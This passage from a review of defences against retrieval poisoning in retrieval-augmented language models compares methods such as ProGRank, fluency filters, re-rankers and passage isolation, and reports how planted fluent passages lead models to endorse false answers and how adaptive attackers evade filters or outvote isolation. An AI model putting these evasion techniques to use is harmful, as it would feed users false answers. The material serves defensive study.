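The two defences also need different computing resources. RAGPart makes the index ten times larger in this setting. RAGMask needs many extra encoder runs for every query. Hiding ten tokens at a time in 20 candidates of 200 tokens each takes 400 runs.

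Neither defence can stop a false document that is on topic. For a query about the location of Mount Everest, a page placing it in Spain is as relevant as one placing it between Nepal and Tibet. *RAGPart & RAGMask* leaves such cases to the answering stage, on the grounds that an encoder represents what a text is about and cannot check whether it is true.

### Ranking by how unstable a match is

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, disturb the comparison of a query and a passage at random and measure how much the encoder's reaction varies. In the main setting they do this 20 times, hiding a tenth of the passage's tokens and switching off random parts of the encoder. Each time they calculate a gradient *g*<sub>r</sub>, which shows how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the encoder's parameters. The parameters themselves stay fixed. The consistency of the gradients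 is

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\lVert \operatorname{avg}_r\, g_r\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{avg}_r \lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

If every run gives the same gradient, Rep is 1. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5). The average has length 0.71 and each gradient has length 1, so Rep is 0.71 and the penalty, −log Rep, is 0.35. A second penalty, capped at 6, depends on the runs whose gradients deviate most from the average.

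The reasoning is that an optimized passage may rank highly because of a few tokens, so the gradient changes abruptly when the disturbance hides them. Yin and colleagues do not claim that all planted passages behave this way. The gradient could change just as abruptly for a legitimate passage that names the query's subject only once, and it could remain stable for a false passage that discusses the subject throughout.

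ProGRank's penalties are large compared with the similarity scores. By the published formula, a deviation of a quarter of the average gradient's length gives a second penalty of 1.87. ProGRank multiplies the penalties by a weight meant to concentrate them on high-scoring passages, but cosine scores usually differ by only a few tenths, so the weight stays close to a half. A passage with this deviation therefore loses about 0.9 from a score that cannot exceed 1, and the final order can depend more on stability than on relevance.

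Without a defence, language models gave the attacker's answer to between 76% and 91% of questions on each of three datasets, averaged over three attacks. With ProGRank, the rate was 0% on all three. On clean questions, the answer score on HotpotQA fell from 0.440 to 0.304. The score fell from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO and rose from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions, but both changes are smaller than the spread in the results.

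ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per query on average. Each query had only 50 clean passages, so the results are weak evidence about collections of millions. Yin and colleagues suggest running ProGRank only on a short list from an ordinary search.

### Filters against fluent text

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested several layers of defence against an attack that rewrites a relevant passage to state a false answer while staying fluent and easy to retrieve. The tests used Contriever, 361,000 passages, and one planted passage for each of 3,452 questions. Without a defence, the planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the language model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%.

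A fluency filter rejects passages with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. Qian set the limit at 50, just above the 95th percentile for honest passages. The filter caught 94.2% of passages made by the older token-replacement attack but only 8.7% of the fluent ones, not much more than the roughly 5% of honest passages it rejects. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, paraphrased planted documents had a lower perplexity than honest ones, 74 against 143. Human readers did only a little better on Qian's passages, flagging 14.7% of them and 7.3% of honest ones.

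An outlier detector flags embeddings that lie far from those of genuine passages. Qian's version caught 72.4% of the older planted passages and 31.6% of the fluent ones. The fluent passages began as real text on the right subject, so their embeddings tend to lie among genuine ones. The 31.6% is hard to interpret because Qian does not report how many genuine passages the detector flags.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compares ten defences on the same candidate documents. One detector at first rejected 94.5% of honest medical documents, partly because the researchers had calibrated it on only 199 documents, fewer than the embeddings' 384 dimensions. After they corrected the calibration, it rejected 3.5% of the medical documents and 15.4% of those from Natural Questions.

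In the same comparison, four of the eight scoring systems caught every planted medical document. These perfect scores may be misleading, because the planted documents came from a template and their lengths did not overlap with those of legitimate documents, so a detector could have found them by length alone.

### Reading the query and document together

A re-ranker can tell apart documents that a single vector confuses. With 768-number embeddings, every score is the dot product of a query vector and a document vector, which limits the possible rankings. A re-ranker has no such limit because it computes each score from both texts together. It also gives a planted passage no fixed position, so the passage can't gain an advantage by being near many queries. The token-by-token checkers described earlier are a compromise that needs less computation, since they compare vectors that the encoder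 computes separately for each text.

This method is slow because the system cannot score the pairs in advance. At one millisecond per pair, scoring all 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO for one query would take almost two and a half hours. Systems therefore re-rank only a short list from the encoder. If that list contains a correct document for 78% of queries, as with Contriever in the table above, even a perfect re-ranker cannot succeed on more than 78%. It can move a planted document down the list, but it can't recover a genuine one that the encoder missed or that planted documents pushed out.

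Qian's smallest re-ranker, with 22 million parameters, reduced the share of planted passages in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2% and added 120 milliseconds per query. One with 220 million parameters reduced it to 68.4% and added 340 milliseconds. The gain is modest, probably because re-rankers score passages on whether they answer the question, and a fluent false passage does. Re-rankers can also be attacked through their own sensitivities, as Liu and colleagues did with synonyms.

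### Answering from one passage at a time

Passage isolation acts after the search. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and the system takes the most common answer, so one planted passage can affect only one of the answers being counted. Qian tested isolation alone and together with a re-ranker and hybrid search, which combines the encoder's results with BM25's. The combination did not include the fluency filter or the outlier detector.

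| Protection | Planted passage in the top ten | False answer endorsed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 57.5% | |
| Hybrid search | 79.2% | 52.3% | not reported |
| Small re-ranker | 73.2% | 46.8% | 120 ms more |
| Hybrid search and small re-ranker | 67.3% | 41.5% | 120 ms more |
| Isolation, 5 passages | 84.6% | 38.2% | 5 times as long |
| Isolation, 10 passages | 84.6% | 31.4% | 10 times as long |
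| All three, 5 passages | 67.3% | 25.6% | 6 times as long |
| All three, 10 passages | 67.3% | 21.3% | 11 times as long |

The layers seem to work almost independently. If isolation removed the same proportion of false answers after re-ranking as it does alone, the last two rows would be 27.6% and 22.7%, close to the measured values. Even with the slowest combination, the system still presented the false answer as correct for about one question in five.

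Isolation probably fails when the honest passages do not agree on an answer. If one of five passages is correct, one is planted and three contain no answer, the vote is a tie. The same weakness affects clean questions, since many HotpotQA questions need facts from two documents and no single passage can answer them.

Qian reports no clean accuracy for any layer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured clean accuracy for an adapted isolation method on 200 clean questions from each dataset, using a language model as the judge. On Natural Questions, the undefended system answered 92 questions correctly. With isolation, 17 of those answers became wrong, 56 stayed correct, and the judge could not decide on the other 19. On HotpotQA, 5 of 87 correct answers became wrong and 59 stayed correct. They call these results preliminary because the judge agreed with people on correctness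 in only 50 of 98 cases.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attackers who had not adjusted to the defence. *RAGPart & RAGMask* optimized its paraphrasing attack against an encoder with neither defence in place. The paper argues that evading RAGPart would be hard, because a single planted fragment would need an unusually long embedding to dominate the average. But an attacker could make every fragment about the query's subject, and averaging would not dilute them.

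Yin and colleagues tested attacks designed to evade ProGRank. Under these attacks, the language models gave the attacker's answer to only 2–3% of questions, but the paper does not explain how the attacks worked, so it is hard to tell how strong they were.

Qian's attack kept its text below a perplexity of 50, the fluency filter's limit, so that test did involve an attacker who knew that limit. Qian also gave the attacker access to the small re-ranker. Planted passages then reached the top ten for 79.4% of questions, recovering 6.2 of the 11.4 points the attack had lost to the re-ranker. Against hybrid search with the re-ranker, the attacker recovered 4.3 of 17.3 points. Preparing each passage took about three times as long. Qian did not repeat this test with the larger re-rankers or with isolation.

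An attacker who doesn't know the defence in detail may still beat it by planting more passages. Qian's isolation tests used one planted passage per question, but three out of five would win a majority vote. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, isolation let the false answer through on 23% of Natural Questions queries with one planted passage and 57% with five, counting only queries the judge could decide.

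Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that use the spread of similarity scores in the results list. One planted passage often scores far above the rest, although a legitimate document that is the only good answer can also stand out. With the threshold set to reject about 1% of lists without planted passages, two of these detectors each stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks on HotpotQA that used one planted passage. They stopped none of the 96 that used five, which was enough to fill the whole list with similar scores.
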